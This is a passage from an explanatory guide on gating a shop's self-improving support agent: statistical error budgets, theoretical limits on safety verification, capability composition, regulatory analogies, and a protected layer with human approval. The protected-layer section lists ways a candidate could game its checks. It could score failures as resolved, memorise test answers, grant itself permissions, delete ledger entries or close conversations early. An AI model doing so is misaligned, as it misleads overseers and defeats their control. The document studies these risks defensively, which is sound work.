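A third gate that replayed similar conversations would also leave 8%. To reduce that figure, the shop needs a check that uses different evidence, such as one that compares a trial version's payments with the bank's records.

The shop can look for a shared blind spot by planting faults and counting how many get past both gates. If it plants 300 faults and each gate misses 10% of them, about three would get past both gates if the gates were independent, compared with about 24 in the gift-card case. Measuring each gate's miss rate separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

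Asking the proposer to predict what its changes will break adds little protection. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a model improved a coding agent and predicted which tasks each round of edits would fix or break. It predicted 51% of the fixes, compared with 11% for random guesses, but only 11% of the regressions, compared with 5% for random guesses. About 12% of its warnings were correct. A reviewer based on the same language model as the proposer may well miss similar regressions.

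### A forbidden change split into permitted parts

A proposer can evade a hard rule, even unintentionally, by reaching a forbidden result in several steps. Suppose the shop forbids refunds above €50 without approval. One candidate lets the agent issue up to €200 in store credit, which isn't a refund. A later one lets the agent transfer unused credit to a customer's bank account, which previously only a staff member could do. Neither changes the refund limit, but together they let the agent pay out €200 without approval.

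*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that separate checks can't rule this out. Two sets of capabilities can each be safe, yet combining them can make a forbidden capability possible. Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied this kind of privilege escalation for decades. Of 900 task records from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that such dependencies are common, but it doesn't show how often they are dangerous.

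The remedy, on which Spera has a provisional patent, is to check everything the accumulated capabilities make possible:

1. List what the agent could do directly after the promotion, including changes from earlier candidates.
2. Find every known rule of the form "these capabilities together allow that one" whose conditions the list meets, and add the result to the list.
3. Repeat until nothing new appears.
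4. Reject the candidate if the list contains a forbidden capability.

Here the rule would be that issuing credit and transferring credit together allow an unapproved payment. The second candidate completes the pair, so the shop rejects it. The calculation is fast enough to run with the other hard rules in step 1 of the promotion procedure. The shop should include changes still on trial in the calculation, because it may merge them later.

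This method finds only combinations that someone has written down. The shop should therefore also limit the outcome itself, for example by having the payment system block any unapproved transfer above €50, whichever tool requests it. The limit should apply to each customer's total over a set period, so that no one can get around it by splitting one large transfer into four small ones.

### Changes that were never tested together

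Suppose two candidates pass their tests against the same incumbent in the same week. Once the shop promotes the first, the second result no longer applies, because that incumbent has been replaced. Wu and colleagues allow a candidate's promotion only when the live version is still the incumbent it was tested against.

The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing old and new combinations under matched conditions. Let j₀₀ be the score with neither change, j₁₀ and j₀₁ the scores with one change each, and j₁₁ the score with both. The interaction is

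j₁₁ − j₁₀ − j₀₁ + j₀₀.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested parts of evolved agents in this way. On banking tasks, one original agent succeeded 27.4% of the time. Adding one part of its evolved version raised that to 34.4%, and adding another part instead raised it to 32.0%. The complete evolved agent reached only 32.6%. If the evolved agent contained only those two parts, the interaction was −6.4 points. In that case, a team that promoted both parts because each had beaten the original would have scored 1.8 points lower than with the first part alone.

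*Agentic Harness Engineering* found a similar shortfall. New memory, tools and control code (middleware) raised the score by 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points when added separately, gains that sum to 11.1. Combining all three with new system instructions raised it by only 7.3. The instructions alone lowered the score by 2.3 points, which accounts for some of the gap. Several parts also made the agent check its work before finishing, so together they used up its limited steps on repeated checks.

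Changes can also depend on each other. In one of Wang, Wang and colleagues' coding cases, two parts each slightly lowered the success rate, but the complete agent gained 2.7 points. Differences this small may be partly noise. Still, the shop should let the proposer submit interdependent changes as one candidate, since it might reject both if it tested them separately.

For independent changes, the shop can adapt the method in *HarnessCompass* (2026), which develops two variants of an agent in parallel and makes the better one the fixed base. The system then considers the other variant's changes one by one, keeps the useful ones and looks for redundancy in the combined version. At the shop, each addition would be a new candidate, tested against the new incumbent and charged to the risk budget separately. Testing all the changes together would need only one charge, but a large gain from one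 change could hide a loss from another.

Some pairs of changes don't need a joint test. *EvolveNet* (2026) proves that the interaction between two changes is at most twice the share of tasks on which both are active. Each task is scored between 0 and 1, so the interaction on one task lies between −2 and 2, and it is zero unless both changes affect that task. If one candidate affects only gift-card payments, another affects only address changes, and 0.2% of conversations involve both, the interaction can change the resolution rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. If one candidate changes the prompt used in every conversation and the other changes a refund tool used in 6% of them, the limit is 12 points, and the shop should test the two together.

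This bound covers only the average score, and it holds only if the shop knows which conversations each change affects. A payment error in the 0.2% of conversations where both changes are active could still be expensive, so the shop should test any pair that involves money or personal data together, however small the overlap.

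## Decide what happens when the budget runs out

Every confirmation test uses up part of the shop's error budget, and the promotion procedure never restores any of it. After enough tests, promoting a candidate requires more evidence than the shop can gather, or becomes impossible. The shop then has to stop, decide in some other way, or accept more risk than it planned. Three theoretical results describe such limits, but each depends on conditions that the shop can sometimes change.

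### Why late promotions are harder to win

If the shop splits 5% equally among 100 tests, the budget runs out after the 100th. Under a decreasing schedule such as δ/[k(k + 1)], it never runs out, but each test gets a smaller share than the one before. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) describes such a budget as wealth that can only fall, so that after enough tests nearly every candidate fails, which statisticians call alpha-death.

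Wu and colleagues calculated how quickly it sets in for the test in their simulated loops. The candidate has a true gain of 0.10 (a 55% win rate), and the test may use at most 512 observations. Power is the chance that the gate promotes this candidate once its confirmation test has begun.

| Test | Power of their test | Highest power any test could have |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 5% test | 28.7% | 73.3% |
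| k = 1 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| k = 2 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| k = 10 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| k = 40 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The first row shows that their test is far from the best possible, partly because its stake is too large for such a small gain. But even a perfect test would miss this candidate more than 85% of the time at k = 10, because 512 observations don't provide enough evidence at that error level. A mixture that included smaller stakes did even worse, with a power of 1.7%. The candidate must first pass a four-observation screen, which it does 39% of the time, so the loop would promote fewer than 2% of such candidates at the tenth test.

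More data would solve this problem. For a simple fixed-sample test, Wu and colleagues show that a candidate with a true gain μ passes test k with probability at least 1 − β if the number of observations is more than

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))².

To have an 80% chance of promoting a candidate with a gain of 0.10, a test needs about 1,800 observations at a 5% level, 3,270 at the tenth test and 5,770 at the thousandth. The shop's betting test behaves similarly. At the thousandth test, a candidate with a 60% win rate would need about 4,900 conversations, and the shop has enough for 18 such tests a quarter. A lifetime budget therefore doesn't have to stop a loop that can collect more data for each test.

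An error budget that grows with each discovery can still run out. *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) proves that alpha-investing ends after a finite number of tests if power is close to zero or nearly every candidate is useless. This may apply to an agent whose obvious faults are already fixed, because few of the proposer's later ideas will be real improvements.

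### Scrivens's impossibility argument

A stronger claim comes from Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint. It concerns gates that classify each change as safe or unsafe from a set of measured features. At step n, let δ_n be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change, and t_n the chance that it accepts a safe one. A self-improving system would ideally have

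δ_1 + δ_2 + … finite, and t_1 + t_2 + … infinite.

The first condition bounds the total risk, and the second lets the system keep accepting safe changes forever. Scrivens argues that a classifier can't meet both if safe and unsafe changes overlap, meaning that any features a safe change might have could also belong to an unsafe one.

Let r be how many times more common a set of features is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. The share of safe changes that the gate accepts equals the average, over unsafe changes, of r for those it accepts and zero for the rest. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, then gives for any a > 1

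t_n ≤ (average of r^a)^(1/a) × δ_n^((a − 1)/a) = C × δ_n^b,

where b = (a − 1)/a is less than one. Suppose the shop tightens the gate so that δ_n = c/n^p with p above 1, which keeps the total risk finite. Then t_n is at most a constant divided by n^(pb). If the average of r^a is finite for some a above p/(p − 1), pb is also above 1, and the total of the t_n is finite too. With δ_n falling as 1/n², for example, a = 3 makes the limit on t_n fall as 1/n^(4/3), which has a finite sum.

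Requiring several classifiers to agree doesn't avoid the bound, because together they form a single classifier. The inequality for each step is standard, as Scrivens acknowledges, and the new part is applying it across a whole sequence of changes.

The argument doesn't hold if δ_n shrinks as slowly as 1/(n ln² n). The sum of δ_n is then finite but the sum of δ_n^b is infinite, so the bound no longer limits the number of safe changes. Scrivens accepts that the best classifier could meet both conditions in this case.

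For a fixed number of steps N and a total risk B, Scrivens gives a ceiling that applies to slow schedules as well. If the features reduce to one score with a normal distribution, and safe and unsafe changes have average scores s standard deviations apart, the gate can accept at most

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + s)

safe changes on average, where Φ is the normal distribution function. The best schedule splits B equally. With s = 1 and B = 1, the ceiling compares as follows with a verifier that makes no mistakes and accepts half of all safe changes:

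| Steps | Classifier, at most | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 500,000 |

A total risk of 1 is also generous. With the shop's 5%, the classifier's ceiling at a million steps would be about 8.

The proposed solution is sound verification, which accepts a change only when there is a proof that it is safe. Scrivens's example is a robot controller that always stays at least a distance m from any obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios. If moving its parameters by a distance x shifts the robot's path by at most L × x, any change smaller than m/L is safe. The verifier accepts these changes and rejects all others. Its false acceptance rate is zero, so it uses none of the risk budget.

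### How far the argument reaches

For 200 steps and a 5% budget, the ceiling is about one safe change when the separation s is 1 and 63 when s is 3. If the overlap comes from noisy measurement, separation grows with the square root of the amount of data, so nine times as many conversations would raise s from 1 to 3. Scrivens's proofs assume that the overlap stays the same or at least bounded, which rules out this remedy. But if the overlap comes from something the features leave out, such as customers who pay by gift card, more conversations of the same kind won't separate the two groups.

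The results also assume continuous parameters, such as a model's weights. Most of the shop's candidates change prompts, tools or code, which are discrete, and Scrivens leaves the discrete case to future work. The totals count all safe changes accepted, so a verifier could accept 500,000 harmless edits without improving the agent.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports experiments in which eighteen classifier gates for a small simulated robot controller all failed the two conditions. But most accepted unsafe changes at a fairly steady rate, so their total risk was bound to keep growing. The experiments don't show what a classifier with an increasingly strict threshold could have achieved.

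The verifier accepted all 500 test changes with no false acceptances, but those changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones given to the classifiers. A typical change of the original size would have been about 21 times the permitted radius. When the controller improved itself inside the radius, its score rose by 3% and it used 95% of the available distance. To go further, it had to stop, verify its new position and calculate a new radius. On a simulated robot arm, ten rounds of this process raised the reward by 4.31 points.

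For language models, the verifier relied on an estimate of L, so its zero error rate depends on that estimate. The definition of safety was also weak. In a test on GPT-2, a change counted as safe if the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes inside the radius passed, but so did 92 of the 100 outside it. On a larger model, a stricter test with 50 prompts revealed 20 violations that a simpler check had missed.

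Risk can accumulate again when repeated verification relies on estimates. One experiment on the larger model moved through 42 verified regions in turn. If each estimate had a 0.1% chance of making the region too large, the chance of at least one such error would be up to 4.2%. The shop can avoid this where it has a proof, such as that no refund exceeds the payment, but it has no such proof that a new prompt gives customers better answers.

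### Two narrower limits

Wu and colleagues prove a more modest result about tests with limited data. If the shop stops every test after ten untied conversations, a useless candidate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten. Under the schedule 0.05/[k(k + 1)], the allowed error falls below that chance at the seventh test, and from then on the shop can't justify promoting even a candidate that wins every conversation. With 20 untied conversations per test, this happens at the 229th test.

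In general, suppose no test result is ever more than C times as likely with the actual candidate as with a useless one. If the error levels add up to at most δ, and each test would keep to its level for a useless candidate, then

expected number of promotions ≤ C × δ.

Promotions must therefore stop eventually. The bound is too loose to usefully predict when, because C is 2^512 for 512 win-or-lose observations and the limit then has 153 digits. It does apply to the slow schedules that Scrivens's argument doesn't cover. A fixed C makes the chance of a useful promotion shrink as fast as the allowed error, whereas r has no upper limit in Scrivens's normal example. Wu and colleagues stress that their result doesn't mean every system with a lifetime error limit must stop improving.

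The ceiling in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* applies to the agent's score, and it would exist even with an unlimited error budget. The two-gate rule treats the whole allowed change on retained tasks as a possible loss. Near the top of the scale, the remaining failures are too few to make up for it. If Z is the failure rate, D the allowed change and ε the combined evaluation error, the rule can't reliably approve further improvement unless

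current score < 1 − (1 − Z) × D − ε.

For a pass-or-fail score with D at 3 points and ε at 2, the ceiling is about 95%. The paper's second rule can exceed it because it subtracts the losses measured for each candidate instead of the maximum allowed. But confirming small gains takes a lot of testing under any rule. In the worst case, the amount of testing grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the distance from a perfect score. For the second rule, the paper gives a design in which each sample size grows roughly as 1/u², so going from 90% to 99% would make each sample about 100 times larger.

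In all three results, a gate requires more certainty than its evidence can provide. Scrivens's gate runs out of safe changes it can accept, Wu and colleagues' gate runs out of promotions, and the gate in the theory of harnesses runs out of room for improvement. A gate can avoid the first two limits by collecting more data as its error level shrinks. Shared evidence may also help, as in the capacity gate by Wang, Dorchen and Jin, where one guarantee covers every model in a family chosen in advance. Better verification can avoid some limits too, through either a proof that uses none of the error budget or a more precise account of each candidate's losses.

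### Find out what stopped the loop

A long run of rejections can mean that the proposer no longer produces good changes or that the tests are too weak to detect them. More data helps only in the second case. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* recommends drawing a fresh sample of candidates, testing all of them on separate tasks, and estimating how many are good enough to promote. If even the upper estimate is low, the problem is the proposer. If the lower estimate is high and the gate still promotes almost nothing, the problem is probably the gate. Like screening, this sampling uses none of the error budget.

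In the paper's programming experiment, the gate rejected a candidate that appeared to add 14.6 points by solving tasks the agent used to fail. With only 48 validation tasks, the lower bound on that gain was 3.8 points, and the rule required 5. Changing the proposer wouldn't have fixed that. Later runs on other tasks supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points.

### What each response does to the guarantee

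Under a decreasing schedule, the shop has to decide in advance when its budget counts as spent. It could stop when a candidate with a 60% win rate would need more than 4,000 conversations, which happens at about the 210th test. It then has five main options.

Freezing promotions preserves the original guarantee that the chance of any false promotion over the whole run is at most 5%, but the agent stops improving while products and customers change. The shop also needs a separate way to make urgent repairs, such as security fixes, because blocking them would do more harm than good.

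If the shop requires human approval instead, the 5% limit covers only the promotions that the gate made, because a manager's approval doesn't change the result of a failed test. If staff approve 50 further candidates and are wrong about 2% of them, the shop should expect one false promotion, and the chance of at least one is about 64% if the mistakes are independent. People are most useful when they bring different evidence, for example by reading the code or checking refunds by hand. The ledger should list their approvals separately, so that nobody mistakes them for statistically confirmed improvements.

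Collecting more evidence can keep the guarantee and still allow promotions. The betting tests the shop has opened already count against its risk budget, so it can continue them from where they stopped. Suppose candidate F needed a wealth of 400 and had reached 150 when the conversations ran out. With a 60% win rate, it would typically need about 49 more untied conversations, or 290 more including ties. This works only if the incumbent is still the version F was tested against.

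Narrowing what the proposer may change can limit the harm from a mistake, but it doesn't restore any of the error budget already used. The shop could also restrict the loop to changes that an exact check can settle, such as correcting prices in the agent's product descriptions, which a program can compare with the database. If the check is right, these changes add no statistical error, so the original limit on false promotions still holds. Scrivens similarly notes that restricting updates to a region verified in advance can remove the overlap behind the impossibility result.

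Opening a new budget period lets ordinary promotions resume but replaces the lifetime guarantee with a weaker one. Each period has its own limit, and the limits add up:

| Budget | Limit on the chance of any false promotion in ten years | Chance if every period uses its full allowance independently |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for the decade | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% a year | 5% | 4.9% |
| 5% a year | 50% | 40% |
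| 5% a quarter | None below 100% | 87% |

If the shop renews the 5% quarterly budget suggested earlier for the refund tool for ten years, it belongs in the last row. By then, the expected number of false promotions is a more useful figure, and it would still be at most two. To keep the ten-year limit at 5%, the shop could allow 0.5% a year. Every test would then need ten times the wealth it would need with 5% a year divided in the same way, which would take about 670 more conversations for a candidate with a 60% win rate.

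### Refills that happen automatically

A rolling window avoids a sudden reset at the end of each period. In Feng and colleagues' policy for limiting the number of bad approvals, a test's share of the allowed error becomes available again once the test leaves the window. The guarantee covers any single window but not the whole life of the product. They also discuss resetting the allowance whenever a manufacturer produces a superior version, and note that the US Food and Drug Administration in effect does something similar, since every clinical trial starts with a new allowance.

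Another approach gives old results less weight. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) simulated a long series of tests in which only 1% of the candidates were real discoveries and each past result lost 1% of its weight at every step. The ordinary procedure found nothing more once its wealth reached zero. A second version stopped testing when its wealth fell below 5% of the starting amount. It waited until the weighted count of past discoveries was below 0.1, then restarted with its full wealth and could make discoveries again. If the count were one when testing stopped, the wait would last about 229 steps. *e-GAI* (2025) adapts this kind of decaying error rate to e-values.

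These methods suit a company that runs many separate experiments, where an old mistake may no longer matter. But each version of the shop's agent builds on the last, so a false promotion from two years ago may have almost no weight in the error rate and still be part of the code customers use. The shop should therefore combine any such refill with a loss cap measured from a fixed version.

Total risk depends on when the budget is refilled as well as on the size of each refill. If the shop opens a new budget whenever the old one runs out, a proposer that submits twice as many candidates can get twice as many budgets, and the total risk has no limit. If refill dates are fixed in advance, a faster proposer only uses up each period's budget sooner. The shop should record any earlier refill in the ledger as a separate decision to accept more risk, along with the new ten-year total.

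## Set the budget's size and decide who controls it

Whoever decides whether to refill the budget needs to know why it was originally set at that size. The shop's 5% comes from statistical convention, not from an estimate of how much loss the shop can tolerate. Nuclear regulators, medical regulators and the engineers who run large online services have had to limit repeated changes for years. The shop can borrow from their methods, although none fits a loop that writes its own changes.

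### Small increases in nuclear risk

The operator of a US nuclear plant needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for many changes to the requirements the plant runs under. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how an operator can support a request for approval with a probabilistic risk assessment. The assessment models how equipment and people can fail and estimates how often those failures would combine into an accident. Its most important result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core.

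| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, usually without asking for the plant's total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Doesn't normally consider it |

A second set of limits covers accidents that would release a large amount of radioactive material before emergency measures could protect people nearby. Those limits are ten times stricter, and a change has to satisfy both sets.

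The thresholds alone don't stop small increases from adding up. A hundred changes that each add just under 1 in a million would together add nearly 1 in 10,000, which is the guide's limit for the whole plant in the middle row. So under the guide, operators should keep the effects of past changes in the model and list the calculated risk of every change they have submitted for approval but not yet added. The shop can keep a similar list between its weekly comparisons with the January version, when it counts the full margin for each new promotion.

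Operators may combine several changes in one request, so that a reduction in risk from one change offsets an increase from another. But the NRC doesn't want them to accept more risk from a likely event, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in exchange for less risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. If an operator later modifies one part of an approved combination, it has to check whether the rest is still acceptable. Similarly, if the shop promoted candidate E because another change had repaired gift-card payments, it would have to check E again when it replaced that repair.

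A small increase in risk is also only one of five conditions. The change must meet current regulations (unless the operator is asking for an exemption), keep several independent layers of protection, and leave sufficient safety margins. The operator must then monitor the result. The shop similarly combines hard rules with budgets.

The analogy fails mainly because the shop can't calculate a change's effect in the same way. An operator can estimate the effect of replacing a pump from failure records and a model of what the pump protects. The shop has no comparable model of how a reworded prompt leads to a wrong refund, so it has to rely on tests of the whole agent. The NRC's staff also review each request, which would be hard to do for 200 candidates a quarter.

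### Medical software with changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer get approval for some changes to AI-based medical software before making them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says what the plan should contain:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with pass marks set in advance
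- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The current edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps these three parts. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission. It probably needs a new submission for a significant change outside the plan, or for a listed change made without following the protocol.

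The 2024 edition recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the latest modified version, using test data kept separate from the training data. If a change fails because of a problem with the plan itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the change.

To assess combined effects, the manufacturer compares the unmodified device with versions that each include only one of the changes. It then explains how the changes affect one another and describes their cumulative impact. Ten planned changes form 45 pairs, which is manageable, but 200 candidates form 19,900. The guidance does not ask for a numerical limit on the cumulative impact.

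The FDA also controls when the reference version can change. Many devices reach the US market through a comparison with an existing device. If that device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan. A modified version can serve as the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission. This makes bio-creep harder, because the manufacturer can't change its own reference version through a series of small changes.

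The shop can't write a plan like this for most of its candidates, because nobody knows what the proposer will suggest next month. It can approve narrow kinds of change instead, such as rewording a reply without altering any fact, tool or policy in it. The FDA similarly suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on the changes that software makes automatically. Candidate 140 would fall outside any such boundary, so it would need a separate decision.

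### Downtime budgets at Google

In software operations, an error budget limits how often a running service may fail, rather than the chance of a false promotion. The team sets a target, such as 99.9% availability, and the remaining 0.1% is the budget. Google's *Availability Table* converts this into 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) counts failed requests instead, so a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them.

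The two measures can give very different answers. The shop's six-hour outage during a sale used more than eight times the monthly allowance for downtime. Measured by conversations, the shop may fail 30 of the about 30,000 it handles in 30 days, and 900 arrived during the outage, which is 30 times the allowance. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, downtime is usually not a meaningful measure for Google because its services are spread around the world.

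Under Thurgood's policy, a team that has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks stops all releases except fixes for security problems and the most urgent faults. Releases resume when the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and give top priority to at least one fix for the underlying cause. In an example from Google Cloud, half of a service fails for an hour. If engineers still can't explain the failure after a week, they pause new features until the outage is more than 30 days old.

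Google Cloud (2018) recommends a rolling window like this, because the response to an outage then depends less on the date it happened. With fixed calendar months, an outage on the 2nd could stop releases for four weeks, while the same outage on the 30th might stop them for a day.

The shop should copy the idea of counting actual harm against the budget. Its statistical error budget doesn't measure real losses, so the shop needs a separate record of them. But the window works better for outages than for bad promotions, which can stay in the agent long after the harm they caused has left the window.

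A pause also works differently when a model writes the changes. Thurgood describes the budget as an incentive to balance reliability with new features, since developers who want to release features have to make the service reliable first. That incentive doesn't affect the shop's proposer, which will keep writing candidates during a pause. Google Cloud warns that if developers keep working through a freeze, the unreleased changes pile up and almost inevitably cause broken releases once it ends. In four weeks, the shop's proposer would write about 60 candidates, all based on the same incumbent, and promoting one would invalidate any tests of the others. The shop should therefore pause the proposer too, or restrict it to repairs.

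### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a provision similar to the FDA's change plans. It applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it and again after any substantial modification. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the original assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

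These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

An agent that answers questions about orders probably isn't a high-risk system. Providers that these articles do cover still have to judge when many small changes have together altered a system's purpose or compliance, because the definition doesn't set a cumulative limit.

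### From a tolerated loss to an error level

The NRC derives its limit on plant changes from a limit on harm to people. Its safety goals limit the risk from a nuclear plant to 0.1% of the other risks the public faces. It translates that goal into limits on accidents, and its guide limits how much risk one change may add. The NRC had to choose the 0.1%, but most of the later steps are calculation.

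The shop can start in the same way, by comparing the loop with losses it already accepts. Suppose mistakes by its human staff cost €200,000 a quarter, and the directors decide that automated changes may add 5% to that. The shop can then turn the resulting €10,000 into error levels:

1. It chooses the period, here a quarter, and the loss it will tolerate in that period.
2. It holds back a reserve for losses that its tests don't measure.
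3. It sorts changes into classes by how much one bad promotion could cost.
4. It divides the rest of the money among the classes.
5. It calculates how many false promotions each class can afford, and divides that number among the tests it plans to run.

The last step uses two formulas:

allowed false promotions = money for the class / cost of one bad promotion,

error level per test = allowed false promotions / number of tests.

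| Class | Cost of one bad promotion | Money for the quarter | Allowed false promotions | Tests | Error level per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | €500 | €1,500 | 3 | 60 | 5% |
| Order lookup | €20,000 | €2,000 | 0.1 | 12 | 0.83% |
| Refund tool | €200,000 | €4,000 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Reserve | – | €2,500 | – | – | – |

The 5% budget suggested earlier for the refund tool is too large. At €200,000 per mistake, it would allow €10,000 of expected losses, which is the entire sum for the quarter. Reducing it to 2% adds little testing, because a candidate with a 60% win rate would then need about 1,800 conversations instead of 1,550. If every candidate had that win rate, all 82 tests would use about 87,000 of the quarter's 90,000 fresh conversations.

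The calculation probably overstates the losses from false promotions because it counts every one as harmful, although many would have no effect. The table leaves out irreversible harm, such as a leak of customers' addresses, because the shop can't sensibly put a price on it. Hard rules cover changes that could cause such harm, and there is a separate limit on the chance that a detector misses a violation.

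### Which inputs are judgement

Only the last step is arithmetic. The shop has to use its judgement to set the tolerated loss, the reserve, the classes and the division of the money. It also has to estimate the cost of a bad promotion, and its estimate for the refund tool is weak because it may never have had such a fault. If the true cost is €400,000 instead of €200,000, the allowance for the class falls from 2% to 1%. The shop should record each input with a reason and the name of the person who chose it, so that anyone who later disputes the 0.2% can challenge the €200,000 estimate behind it.

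The shop needs the reserve because the error level covers only one way to lose money. A change to the refund tool can raise the resolution rate, and so correctly pass the test, but still pay some customers twice. Suppose four changes to the tool pass each quarter. If each has a 0.1% chance of hiding a €200,000 fault, the expected loss is €800 a quarter, which the reserve can cover. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected loss is €4,000 and the reserve is too small. The shop's record is too short to tell these two cases apart.

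The reserve also covers losses that arrive late. Because of disputed charges, the shop won't know a quarter's actual cost until about two months after it ends. The NRC gives similar reasons for its caution. In its guide, it acknowledges that a more generous policy is possible in theory, but it permits only small increases because of uncertainty and because new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry.

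An acceptable average loss can also include a single loss the shop couldn't survive. With a 2% quarterly allowance for the refund tool, the chance of at least one false promotion over 40 quarters could reach 55% if each quarter used its full allowance independently. If a €200,000 loss would close the shop, the directors should directly limit the chance of that loss. Keeping the chance below 5% over ten years allows 0.125% a quarter. Each of the ten tests would then need about 2,600 conversations, and the shop would have to give up seven wording tests to free enough data.

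Exposing fewer customers to a new version may be cheaper than testing it more strictly. If the loss grows in proportion to traffic, a fault that staff find while the new version serves 5% of customers costs €10,000 instead of €200,000. The refund tool's €4,000 budget would then allow 0.4 false promotions a quarter instead of 0.02. This works only if staff find the fault during the trial, which can take 60 days for disputed charges.

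### The protected layer

The shop's protected layer should contain five items that the proposer and its candidates have no permission to alter:

| Protected item | How a candidate could exploit access | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Score failed conversations as resolved | Run the scoring in a separate system that receives only the agent's replies |
| Confirmation data | Memorise the answers | Give the proposer no access, and report only a pass or fail |
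| Hard rules | Add its own permission to the approved list | Store the rules under an account that the loop can't use |
| Ledger | Delete a failed test and try again | Allow new entries but no changes to old ones |
| Severity classes | Pass off a refund change as a change of wording | Assign the class from what the change can affect, not from the proposer's description |

The last row is easy to overlook. The prompt line about waiving return fees, for example, looked like a simple wording change but affected money. The shop could put any change to text about refunds, fees or credit in the refund class and send unclear cases to a staff member.

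A candidate can also influence its score without touching the protected layer. If the evaluator counts a conversation as resolved whenever the agent closes it, a candidate can improve its score by closing conversations early. The shop needs a measure that the agent doesn't control, such as a staff member's judgement of whether the customer got the right answer. If a language model judges the answers instead, the shop should check a sample of its decisions by hand, because a candidate's replies could contain text that biases the model's decisions.

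The shop can protect the ledger by linking its entries in a hash chain. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry must also rewrite every later one. A person who controls the whole ledger could still do that. If the shop sends the latest hash to an outside party every day, a rewritten ledger would no longer match that party's copy of the hash.

The shop will sometimes have to correct the protected layer, but the correction should apply only to future candidates. If the shop used a corrected rule to reverse old rejections, the team could look for faults in whichever rule had blocked its favourite candidate. The shop can test that candidate again under the new rule, with a new charge to the budget.

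### Seven cycles under one person's authority

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement Under Human Governance* (2026), an August preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a small loop with many of these protections. An AI coding agent improved the software around a language model, mainly the tools that checked the system's own files and history, but didn't change the model itself. In each cycle, the agent could look for one fault and had to write down in advance what would count as success. It then built and tested a repair in a sandbox. The agent could recommend promoting the repair, but only a person could approve the promotion.

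Candidates couldn't change the version they came from, the rules people set, the agent's own privileges or the evidence from earlier cycles. If an idea failed, the agent couldn't replace it with another in the same cycle. This reduces the incentive to keep trying ideas until one passes.

| Cycle | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Promoted a check for missing or altered reference files |
| 2 | Promoted a check of each version's history and rollback path |
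| 3 | Failed, nothing promoted |
| 4 | Promoted a check that combined the file and history rules |
| 5 | Promoted a check of the agent's reports against the actual files |
| 6 and 7 | Found no fault worth repairing |

An investigation of cycle 3 found a mistake in the integrity rules, which treated some files as fixed even though they changed in normal operation. After human review, a new rule applied from then on, but the failure stayed on record. The repair in cycle 5 would also be useful at the shop, because it rejects a candidate if the files don't match what the agent reported, for example if there are extra files or the hashes differ.

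The experiment shows that such a procedure can run, but it gives little evidence of whether human approval catches bad changes. The only failed candidate had already missed the target set in advance. The person approved all four that passed the automatic checks, so human judgement never stopped a change that the checks had let through. The same person designed the rules, ran the experiment and approved the promotions, and the system helped to write its own tests. The experiment also had no common measure of performance, so it can't show how much better the final version was.

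The approach might still work at the shop's scale. If staff spend half an hour on each of 40 promotions a quarter, review takes 20 hours. At 1,000 promotions it would take 500 hours, and reviewers would probably start to approve changes without reading them. The shop should save reviewers' time for changes to the refund tool and data access, and let the gate promote wording changes automatically.

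### Who may promote, refill and overrule

The people who benefit from fast improvement shouldn't also control the limits on it. The shop could divide the work like this:

- The product team runs the proposer and submits candidates.
- A separate evaluation team maintains the protected layer and has no target for the number of promotions.
- One person from each team must approve any change to the refund tool or to data access.
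- The finance director sets the budget and is the only person who can refill it.

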